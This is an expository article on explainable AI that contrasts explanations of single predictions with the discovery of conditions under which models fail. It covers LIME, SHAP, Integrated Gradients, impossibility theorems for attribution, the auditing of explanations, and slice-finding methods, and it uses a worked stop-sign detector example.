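# Explaining Single Outputs and Explaining When a Model Fails

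## Two questions about a model that fails

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". People don't write its rules by hand, and they can't simply read them off a large model after training. Explainable AI is research that tries to make such models understandable. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes explaining individual predictions as one of the field's most popular areas. The aim is to explain why the model produced a particular output, such as refusing a loan or missing a road sign.

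People responsible for a model over thousands of cases often want to know when it fails, meaning the conditions under which its errors are concentrated, so that they can repair it or restrict its use. An explanation of a single output may not tell them this.

### A stop-sign detector

In an invented example, a company tests a stop-sign detector on 1,000 road photographs, each containing a stop sign. The detector finds 900 of the signs and misses 100. An engineer then sorts the photographs by time of day and weather.

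| Photographs | Number | Signs missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night and rain | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Everything else | 920 | 52 | 5.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

"Why did it give this output?" is a question about one of those photographs. The answer is a single-output explanation, known in the literature as a local explanation, which is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. The most common form is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its share in the output. In a photograph, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and an attribution drawn over the image is a heat map.

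Suppose the engineer opens the heat map for a sign that the detector missed at night in heavy rain. The scores are high over the headlight glare on the wet road and close to zero over the sign. This gives the engineer a lead, because according to this method, the road surface had more influence than the sign in this photograph. But the map doesn't show how many of the other 99 misses involve glare, or how often the detector finds the sign despite glare.

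The second gap can be serious. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019), a study of sales forecasting at a retailer, used LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around one input at a time. The features with high scores hardly differed between bad forecasts and acceptable ones, though they should have differed if the attributions accounted for the errors. Advertising costs ranked among the five most important features in 18.8% of the forecasts with large errors and in 18.7% of the reasonable ones. The study covered only one model and one method, but the comparison takes little work, and a reader who sees heat maps only for failures cannot make it.

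The answer to "When does it fail?" is a failure condition, which is a property of inputs or circumstances where a model fails more often than elsewhere, such as "at night in rain." It must be stated so that anyone can test it on new cases. A slice is the set of examples that share a stated property, in this case the 80 photographs in the first row. Lift is the error rate inside a slice minus the error rate outside it, which is about 54 percentage points for this slice.

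The rain-at-night slice makes up 8% of the photographs and holds 48% of the errors. A slice's share of the errors matters as well as its lift. If the detector missed all four signs in a slice of four photographs of signs with stickers, the lift would be about 90 points, but the slice would hold only 4% of the errors. Rain at night is the better place to start, because if the detector did as well there as elsewhere, total misses would fall from 100 to about 57. However, the slice doesn't explain the 52 misses outside it. For any one photograph inside it, the engineer can only estimate the probability of a miss, since the detector found 32 of the 80 signs there.

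Neither the heat map nor the slice shows why the detector fails in rain at night. The training data may have held too few such scenes, or water on the lens may blur the sign. All 80 photographs may also come from one car with a badly aimed camera, in which case the weather isn't the cause. Each cause needs a different fix, and to tell them apart someone has to vary one thing at a time and run the detector again.

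### Why the condition has to be measured

Some object detectors do much worse in the dark, as anyone might guess. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their clear-weather score at night, between 19% and 35% in rain, and at most 3% in fog. At night the score for cars fell by 22% to 34%, and the score for buses fell by more than 75%. However, the night scenes contained only 22 trucks, and trucks count for a quarter of the overall score, so the exact size of the night-time loss is uncertain.

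A traffic-sign system from the chipmaker Qualcomm shows the reverse pattern. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 221,068 driving sequences. It missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day, and 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.52% in clear weather. It missed a larger share of signs on highways (1.16%) and in fog (0.72%) than at night.

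The results are compatible, because the systems and their jobs differ. Qualcomm's system combines cameras with lidar, a laser sensor that works without daylight, and it follows each sign over many video frames. Traffic signs, unlike buses, also have coatings that reflect headlight beams back. Lazar and colleagues conjecture that signs stand out better against a dark background, and that cars go more slowly at night and in bad weather, so the system records each sign in more frames. They also warn that human checkers find distant signs harder to verify in the dark, which makes the night figure a lower bound. Still, a certifier who had assumed that night was the dangerous time for this system would have focused on the wrong conditions.

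A condition can also bring other differences with it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware, reports results separately for dense traffic, rain, unlit rural roads and unfamiliar signs. Signs appeared in 71% of the frames from dense traffic and 13% of those from unlit roads. The system ran at 42 frames a second on the unlit roads and 32 in dense traffic, because the unlit roads had fewer signs to classify and the system missed some of them. Its higher speed there therefore doesn't show that darkness was an easy condition.

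### Averages and general logic

Average accuracy doesn't show when a model fails. The stop-sign detector would still be 90% accurate if its misses were spread evenly across all weathers. The figure also holds only for the mix of photographs in the test. The same detector would miss about 22% of stop signs in a place where 30% of driving happens on rainy nights, and 5.7% where it never rains at night.

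*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of models that detect harmful content, similarly argues that good aggregate scores don't explain why predictions failed in particular scenarios. It computes attributions for representative examples of each type of error and looks for recurring patterns. This is a reasonable way to use single outputs to form a hypothesis about when a model fails. Because the pattern comes from a few chosen examples, testing the hypothesis requires counting how often the model fails when the pattern is present and when it is absent.

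A global explanation describes a model's general logic for all inputs at once. Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Global vs Local Explanations*, give the example of a small decision tree that stands in for a model recommending whether to play tennis. The tree first splits days by weather outlook. On sunny days, it recommends playing only if the humidity is normal. A reader can use the tree to work out the recommendation for any day, but not whether that recommendation is good. A global explanation need not show the model's errors, because an error is a mismatch between the model and the world, and the explanation describes only the model.

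*Towards Automated Error Analysis* (Gao, Singh and Mooney, 2022) gives a rule for when ViLBERT, a model that answers questions about images, is likely to fail. When a question begins with "what" and asks about a letter, ViLBERT has an 82.7% chance of getting it wrong. The rule gives an error rate for a kind of input without describing the model's inner workings, and anyone with more questions of that kind can check it. Such rules can miss most of a model's errors. The 404 rules that Gao and colleagues collected for ViLBERT accounted for 14.1% of its errors.

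Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) make a similar distinction in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They describe explainable AI as an attempt to describe why a system produced a certain output. Their "behavior descriptions" instead state what the system tends to do on a subgroup of cases, such as a spam filter wrongly flagging marketing emails 53% of the time. They see the two as complementary.

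### One investigation that asks both

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), groups together nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare or something in the air had degraded the cameras' view and the system failed to detect the problem or to alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

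Nine crashes with something in common do not yet establish a failure condition. Without a count of the drives that passed safely through glare, we cannot calculate the error rate inside the slice, or its lift. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that would allow some comparison. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asked which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognize. For each crash, it requested the software version, the alerts to the driver, the time between the last alert and the crash, the speed at impact and any video.

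The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This definition includes the failure itself. That suits an investigator setting the scope of an inquiry, but a driver could not use it to judge in advance whether the system will fail in a particular fog. Elsewhere in the letter, NHTSA asks for measures of severity such as visibility range and fog density. A driver or a sensor could check a condition stated in those terms, such as "visibility under 100 meters," before anything goes wrong.

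### A test, and the people who apply it

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature on explaining AI to its users, says that a successful explanation should enable the user to predict correctly what the system will do in given cases, including cases it gets wrong. Where safety is at stake, the standard should also include prevention, so the test is whether the explanation lets its reader predict or prevent failures on cases not yet seen.

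The stop-sign slice passes if the detector again misses about 60% of the signs in new photographs from rainy nights. The heat map passes if an engineer who has studied it can predict, better than a colleague who has not seen it, which new photographs the detector will fail on. Showing that a fix would prevent failures takes separate evidence. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the part of the system that detects a degraded view might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

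Readers need to predict different things depending on their jobs. Developers can use a slice to decide what to fix first and single-output explanations to look for possible causes. In practice, developers have been the main readers of single-output explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that engineers and data scientists mostly used them to check models before release, and that organizations seldom showed them to end users.

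Auditors look for failures that a system's developer has not found or has not disclosed. They often start without a suspicious output, so an explanation of one output is of limited use until they know which output to pick. Slice discovery, an automated search for slices with high error rates, is more directly useful to them. Certifiers decide whether and where a system may be used. They need to know its error rate under the conditions of intended use, so a certifier for a city with wet winters would need the 60% figure far more than the 10% one.

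Early work on explanations offered little specifically for these two groups. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) divided stakeholders into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and listed auditability among the ethicists' concerns. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) treats regulators and auditors as a separate group, and points out that the formal documentation they may demand can conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

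Overseers watch a system at work and decide case by case whether to accept its output. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes an operator who monitors the system and can stop it from one who must approve every output before anyone acts on it. Knowing a failure condition is very useful to the first operator, who can, for example, take over the driving whenever it rains after dark. The second operator judges one output at a time and needs a reason to doubt that particular output, which a 60% error rate provides only in part.

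People affected by a decision want to contest it or have it corrected, a need that *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists separately from those of developers and decision-makers. The test fits them least well, because someone hurt at a junction wants an account of what the car did that night, which can be worth having even if it doesn't help predict what will happen at the next junction. Even so, a record showing that the manufacturer knew about the rainy-night slice might help the complaint more than a heat map of the missed sign.

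## What an attribution computes and what it implies about other inputs

An attribution describes one output, but its readers often want to know about others, such as whether a slightly higher income would have secured a loan or whether a detector would have found a sign without the glare. How much they can infer from the scores depends on how the method computes them. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, three of the best-known methods, all evaluate the model on altered versions of the input and differ mainly in which versions they use.

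### Three ways to score features

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs no access to the model's inner workings, and it has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, such as a text with some of its words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
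4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results. Each feature's coefficient is its score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write the last two steps as a search for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\beta \cdot x' - f(x'))^2\right] + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x'$ is a random copy from the neighborhood of the input. Sampling most copies close to the input has the same effect as the weights, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small.

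LIME can expose a model's reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that is associated with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. In an example from *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), a classifier distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 92.4% accuracy, but LIME's scores revealed that it relied on a quirk of the dataset and would not have worked well on such texts in the real world. The scores depend on which copies LIME happens to draw, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

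SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the features, and the payoff is the model's output. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much the output changes when feature $j$ joins, and averages that change over every possible order:

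$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is the set already present, and $v(S)$ is the output when only those are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

Suppose a simple model estimates how confident the stop-sign detector will be from whether it is night and whether it is raining. Its estimate is 0.9 for a dry day, 0.8 for a dry night, 0.8 for a rainy day and 0.3 for a rainy night. To explain the 0.3, we compare it with the 0.9 for a dry day and add one condition at a time. Adding night first lowers the estimate by 0.1, and then adding rain lowers it by 0.5. In the other order, rain lowers it by 0.1 and night by 0.5. Each feature's score is the average of its two effects, −0.3. The two scores add up to the total drop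 of 0.6, but neither predicts what happens when only one condition changes. If the rain stops, the estimate rises by 0.5, not 0.3.

A model cannot run with a feature missing, so $v$ needs stand-in values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to choose them. Baseline SHAP takes them from one fixed reference input. Interventional SHAP draws them from other examples and ignores how they normally go together with the present features. Conditional SHAP averages only over examples that match the present features. Popular programs typically compute interventional SHAP, which can run the model on impossible inputs, such as a soaked road in dry weather. Conditional SHAP avoids these inputs, but it can give a large score to a feature that has no effect on the model if that feature goes together with one that does.

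Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output has three desirable properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Roughly, the scores add up to the output, absent features get a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model comes to depend on it more. The proof determines how to divide the output for a given $v$, but not which $v$ to choose.

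Integrated Gradients, the subject of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), requires the model's gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. The user picks a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and the program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input $x$, so that the picture gradually brightens. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

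$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

A program approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps. The choice of baseline can greatly affect the scores. If the baseline is a black image, $x_j - x'_j$ is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels, which are common in photographs taken at night, score zero however much the model depends on them.

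Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort choices like these into five kinds. SHAP requires a value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Integrated Gradients requires a reference and a path, and LIME requires a setting for how far the altered copies may stray. Methods that pass a quantity backward through a network's layers require a rule for dividing it at each layer. The results depend on these choices, but users rarely see them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices, which would let other people reproduce a heat map and see why two heat maps differ. Readers would still need to know what the scores imply about the model's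 behavior.

### Same score, different behavior

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties that their proponents regard as strengths. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$$

The baseline $X'$ is usually a single input for Integrated Gradients and the training data for SHAP. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) similarly interprets each score as a feature's contribution to the change in output.

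Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, feature $j$ gets the same score that it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. *A Rigorous Study* uses "linear" for a different property, which concerns weighted combinations of several models. Neither LIME nor the plain gradient is both complete and linear.

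When a model has only one feature, completeness determines that feature's attribution score. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, the score must be $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| $2x - x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9898 |

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other complete method give all three functions a score of 1. But a small increase in $x$ from the input raises the output of $x$, leaves that of $2x - x^2$ almost unchanged and lowers that of $3x - 2x^2$. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, while the effect of a small change depends only on the slope at the input. For $3x - 2x^2$, the slope falls steadily from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so its average is 1. LIME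 would do better here, because a straight line fitted to points spread evenly around $x = 1$ has the correct slope for all three functions.

Functions that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. The function $0.5 + |x - 0.5|$ equals $x$ above 0.5, so a small change at $x = 1$ has the same effect on both functions. But the first function outputs 1 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so its score is zero.

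People read attribution scores as statements about what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. A Shapley value of zero does not establish that the criterion had no effect.

### The impossibility theorems

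Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user looks at the scores for an input $x$ to decide between two accounts of what the output does when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user can apply any rule that turns the scores into a probability of answering "falls." The rule's specificity is its worst-case probability of correctly answering "rises" among all models whose output rises, and its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for "falls." The two sum to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores, such as tossing a coin (0.5 on both) or always answering "falls" (specificity 0, sensitivity 1).

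The main theorem is that no rule can beat guessing if it uses only the scores from a complete and linear method:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around $x$, and the baseline includes values more than $\delta$ away. A single training example or a black image can be enough for such a baseline. Second, the class of possible models includes models that show either behavior near $x$ and follow straight lines farther out. Reasonably sized neural networks with the common ReLU activation meet this second assumption because they are piecewise linear.

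The proof uses the same freedom as the functions in the table. Let $g$ be any behavior near $x$. For a single feature, completeness requires the score to be $g(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$. If we keep the model equal to $g$ within $\delta$ of $x$ and tilt the line outside that range, the average output on the baseline changes, and therefore the score, but the behavior near $x$ stays the same. The right tilt can produce any score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because each feature's score then depends only on that feature's function.

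A model whose output rises can therefore have the same scores as one whose output falls. The rule has to treat them alike, so raising its probability of being right about one model lowers it equally for the other. SHAP has both of the properties in the theorem, and its unreliability follows from them. Sarpong and Commey misread the result when they summarize it as showing that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

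The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training may seldom produce. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. One is a calculation for models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, which are too simple for the main theorem to apply. At $x = 1$, and for baselines where $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these models.

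The other reply is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were sets of images. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find out how the networks behaved, they made 20 copies of each example, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies. They then checked if the attribution scores could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

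SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The choice of baseline affected Integrated Gradients, but a user could not have known in advance which one to choose. On some of the tables, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide.

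The image results call for some caution because the experiments tested ten individual pixels at a time as separate features, whereas people reading a heat map look at regions. The theorem also covers groups of features, so scoring regions instead is not guaranteed to avoid the problem, but the experiments don't show how poorly region scores would do in practice.

Anyone who can run the model has a more direct option, which is to change the feature and see what happens. This is a counterfactual experiment: changing one thing in the input, running the model again and measuring whether its behavior changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to discover that a model is sensitive to a feature. Suppose that the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and that the user cares about changes of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output within a distance $\delta$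 of the input. After $n$ runs with random values of the feature, there is no risk of a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a sensitive model is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, an output change of 1% and a feature change of up to 5%, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes about 20,000 runs to reach 90%. Knowing $L$ does not solve the problem for SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because the impossibility result still holds for models with the limit $L$.

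The experimenter also has to decide which feature to change. Attributions can help identify candidates, as LIME did for the newsgroup classifier, and testing a wrong one wastes only a few runs.

### Where explanations do carry information

The theorems don't rule out every use of attribution. If the model is linear, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues compared recover its behavior exactly. The plain gradient can also reliably separate features that matter from features that don't, if the changes to the input are small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for tiny changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

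But the gradient doesn't show how small is small enough. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what an explanation adds to what the user already knows about the model. They start with all the functions that the model could be, given its output for $x$, and remove those that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this reduces the number of output patterns that the functions can produce on a random sample of inputs. This is a weak requirement, since an explanation meets it by restricting the model's behavior in even a tiny region, as long as a random input has some chance of landing there.

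Gradients are uninformative when the user knows only that the model is differentiable. For example, if a model's graph is a straight line with tiny wiggles, the gradient at any one point depends on the wiggles, while the outputs elsewhere depend almost entirely on the line. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows limits on how steep the model is and how fast its gradient can change. Similarly, SHAP scores for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, are uninformative if the tree can have any depth, but informative if the user knows a maximum depth. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. This is a problem for people who average SHAP scores over many cases to understand a model as a whole.

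Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, gives the user a rule instead of scores. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and under which the model mostly gives the same output. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get the same output as $x$. For a sign that the stop-sign detector missed on a rainy night, "night and rain" would be an anchor with 8% coverage and 60% precision. This anchor is also a failure condition only because every photograph in that test contains a stop sign, so the output "no sign" is always wrong. An anchor describes inputs that mostly get the same output, whether or not that output is correct.

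Günther and colleagues find that an anchor with 100% precision is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it settles the output for a whole region. An anchor with lower precision is not, since the exceptions could lie anywhere in the region. By this standard, the failure condition "night and rain, 60% missed" would be uninformative, although it predicts fairly well how many signs the detector will miss on new rainy nights. The definition counts only what a user can rule out with certainty, but someone deciding where to use a detector can work with probabilities. Günther and colleagues leave open what probabilistic conclusions users can draw from many explanations. Their results cover only tabular data. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging, where a misleading hint may do little harm.

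A counterfactual explanation is meant to identify the nearest input that would have received a different output. If it is the nearest, every input closer to the original must have the same output as the original. In practice, programs search for an input that is fairly close and can't guarantee that it is the closest. Without that guarantee, the explanation establishes the output for only one more input.

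### Checking explanations, and checking models with them

Outsiders may want to check whether a company's explanations of its own model's decisions are true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this takes. It defines a local explanation as a region around the input plus a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. Anchors have this form, as do LIME and gradients if read as linear rules for a small neighborhood. SHAP doesn't, because it is unclear which region or rule its scores correspond to. The auditor gets a random sample of cases with the model's outputs and explanations, but cannot run the model on other inputs. From this sample, they try to estimate how many of the explanations are wrong for more than a tolerable share of their region.

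The answer depends mainly on what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality, the share of all cases that fall within the smallest region covered by an explanation. To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. If that region holds a share $\lambda$ of all cases, the auditor must draw about $1/\lambda$ random cases to get one. They prove that for any auditor with much less data than this, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong. They also describe a procedure that succeeds with an amount of data proportional to $1/\lambda$.

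This is not a problem for a region as large as "night and rain," where a sample of 1,000 photographs contains about 80 cases. But regions can be extremely small when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example where the data lie on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For a point on the outer sphere, either a linear explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or its region holds at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with ten features and less than one in $10^{47}$ with 100. They expect heat maps to have the same problem, since a linear rule taken from one photograph would work for hardly any other natural photograph, but they did not measure this.

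In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) reach a more encouraging conclusion about a different task. Their auditor uses explanations to check whether changing a particular feature, such as an applicant's gender, ever changes the prediction of a company's model. The auditor knows what type of model it is and can choose which inputs to submit, and the company answers truthfully. Without explanations, the auditor could submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of all such pairs get different predictions, the auditor would need about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

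For a linear classifier, a single query is enough to tell whether a feature has an effect, if the company returns a true counterfactual explanation. The smallest change that alters the prediction is in the direction of the model's weights, so the feature has an effect exactly when the counterfactual changes it. Anchors are less powerful, and in the worst case they save no queries because they cover only points whose labels the auditor could have worked out anyway. Typical anchors did much better in experiments, giving the auditor up to 30 extra labeled points per query and, on a dataset about adults' incomes, cutting the number of queries needed to learn the classifier by more than half. For decision trees, the company can explain a prediction by giving the path that the input took through the tree. With these explanations, the auditor needed 54 queries on average for a tree of depth 15 on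 credit default data, compared with 905 for random testing.

The two papers are compatible. Yadav and colleagues study simple models of a known type, and in the analysis by Günther and colleagues, this sort of background knowledge makes explanations informative. Yadav and colleagues also assume that the company is honest. If the company might lie about its explanations, the auditor has to verify them, and checking an anchor's precision to within a margin $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. Random testing can detect a sensitivity that affects a share $\Delta$ of pairs with only about $1/\Delta$ samples. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend doing without anchors when the risk of lying is high. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that an auditor who can't trust the company needs more access to the model than its outputs and explanations provide.

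### The cost of exact answers

Even with full access to a model, an exact explanation can take too long to compute. The SHAP formula covers every subset of the features, and 30 features already have about a billion subsets. Marzouk and colleagues show that computing exact baseline and interventional SHAP scores takes polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and groups of trees that jointly predict a number. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For neural networks the problem is intractable under standard assumptions, even with baseline SHAP, the simplest version. Conditional SHAP is intractable for a single decision tree if the data distribution is just a given dataset. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that an efficient method for computing SHAP yields one for the more basic task of computing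 the model's average output, and vice versa.

Marzouk and colleagues also consider global SHAP scores, which average a feature's scores over all inputs. These are often tractable when the scores for single inputs are. However, positive and negative scores can cancel out. For example, if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then a feature's interventional score is the value of its function minus that function's average. Its global score is therefore zero, however strongly the feature affects individual outputs.

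In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compare how much computation it takes to explain one output and to explain a whole model. In both cases, they look for the smallest sufficient set of features. For one input, a set is sufficient if keeping its features at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. For the whole model, the same set has to be sufficient for every input.

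| Model | Smallest set for one input | Smallest set for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and they believe $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are even harder. A single output of a linear classifier is easy to explain because each feature's weight and value give its exact contribution. For trees and neural networks, explaining one output is harder than explaining the whole model. A single output can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, while the whole model has only one.

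The single set for the whole model contains every feature that is necessary for the output on at least one input. For a large network, it could include almost all features, which limits its usefulness. It is mainly useful for ruling features out. For example, an auditor could use it to prove that a feature such as gender never affects the output.

These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and estimates can take much less computation. Computing exactly what share of inputs keep the same output when some features are fixed is intractable even for a linear classifier. But about 740 random samples are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is, by the bound that Yadav and colleagues use for anchors. If the correct answer for each sample is also known, the same number of samples gives an equally precise estimate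 of the model's error rate on inputs with those features fixed.

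## How groups of failing inputs are found

Estimating a model's error rate on rainy nights takes only a few hundred labeled examples, but someone has to think of checking rainy nights first. Slice discovery automates this search. A program takes a set of test examples, the correct answer for each and the model's outputs, and returns groups of examples on which the model fails unusually often. It can't check every group. If a table describes each example by ten attributes with five possible values each, specifying values for one or more attributes gives about 60 million possible groups, and photographs don't come with such a table.

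### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, define a slice as a combination of attribute values, such as "country is Germany and gender is male." Their program, Slice Finder, divides numeric attributes such as age into ranges. It then compares the model's average loss (an error measure that also penalizes misplaced confidence) inside a slice $S$ with the average loss on all the other examples, $S'$. The result is an effect size:

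$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S) - \psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here $\psi$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses on individual examples. An effect size of 1 means the two averages differ by about one standard deviation. To qualify, a slice must have an effect size above a minimum that the user sets and pass a statistical test. Slice Finder lists the slices with the fewest conditions first, and larger slices before smaller ones.

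In one example, a model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall, 0.45 for people in professional occupations and 0.41 for men. Yet the effect size was larger for men (0.28) than for professionals (0.18), because each group is compared with everyone outside it. The average loss was only 0.22 for women, compared with about 0.33 for people outside professional occupations.

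Slice Finder can either train a decision tree to separate the model's errors from its correct answers, which gives slices that don't overlap, or start from single conditions and combine them step by step until it has as many slices as the user wants. In both cases it omits a slice if a simpler one already qualifies. If "night" qualifies, Slice Finder doesn't report "night and rain," even if the detector missed most of the signs on rainy nights. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the slices with the largest errors.

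Their own program, SliceLine, gives each slice a single score:

$$sc(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

The first term is higher when the average error inside the slice, $\bar e_S$, is high compared with the overall average, $\bar e$. The second lowers the score of slices that contain a small share of the $n$ examples. The user chooses the weight $\alpha$ and the number of slices, $K$. SliceLine returns the $K$ highest-scoring slices among those that score above zero and contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is more.

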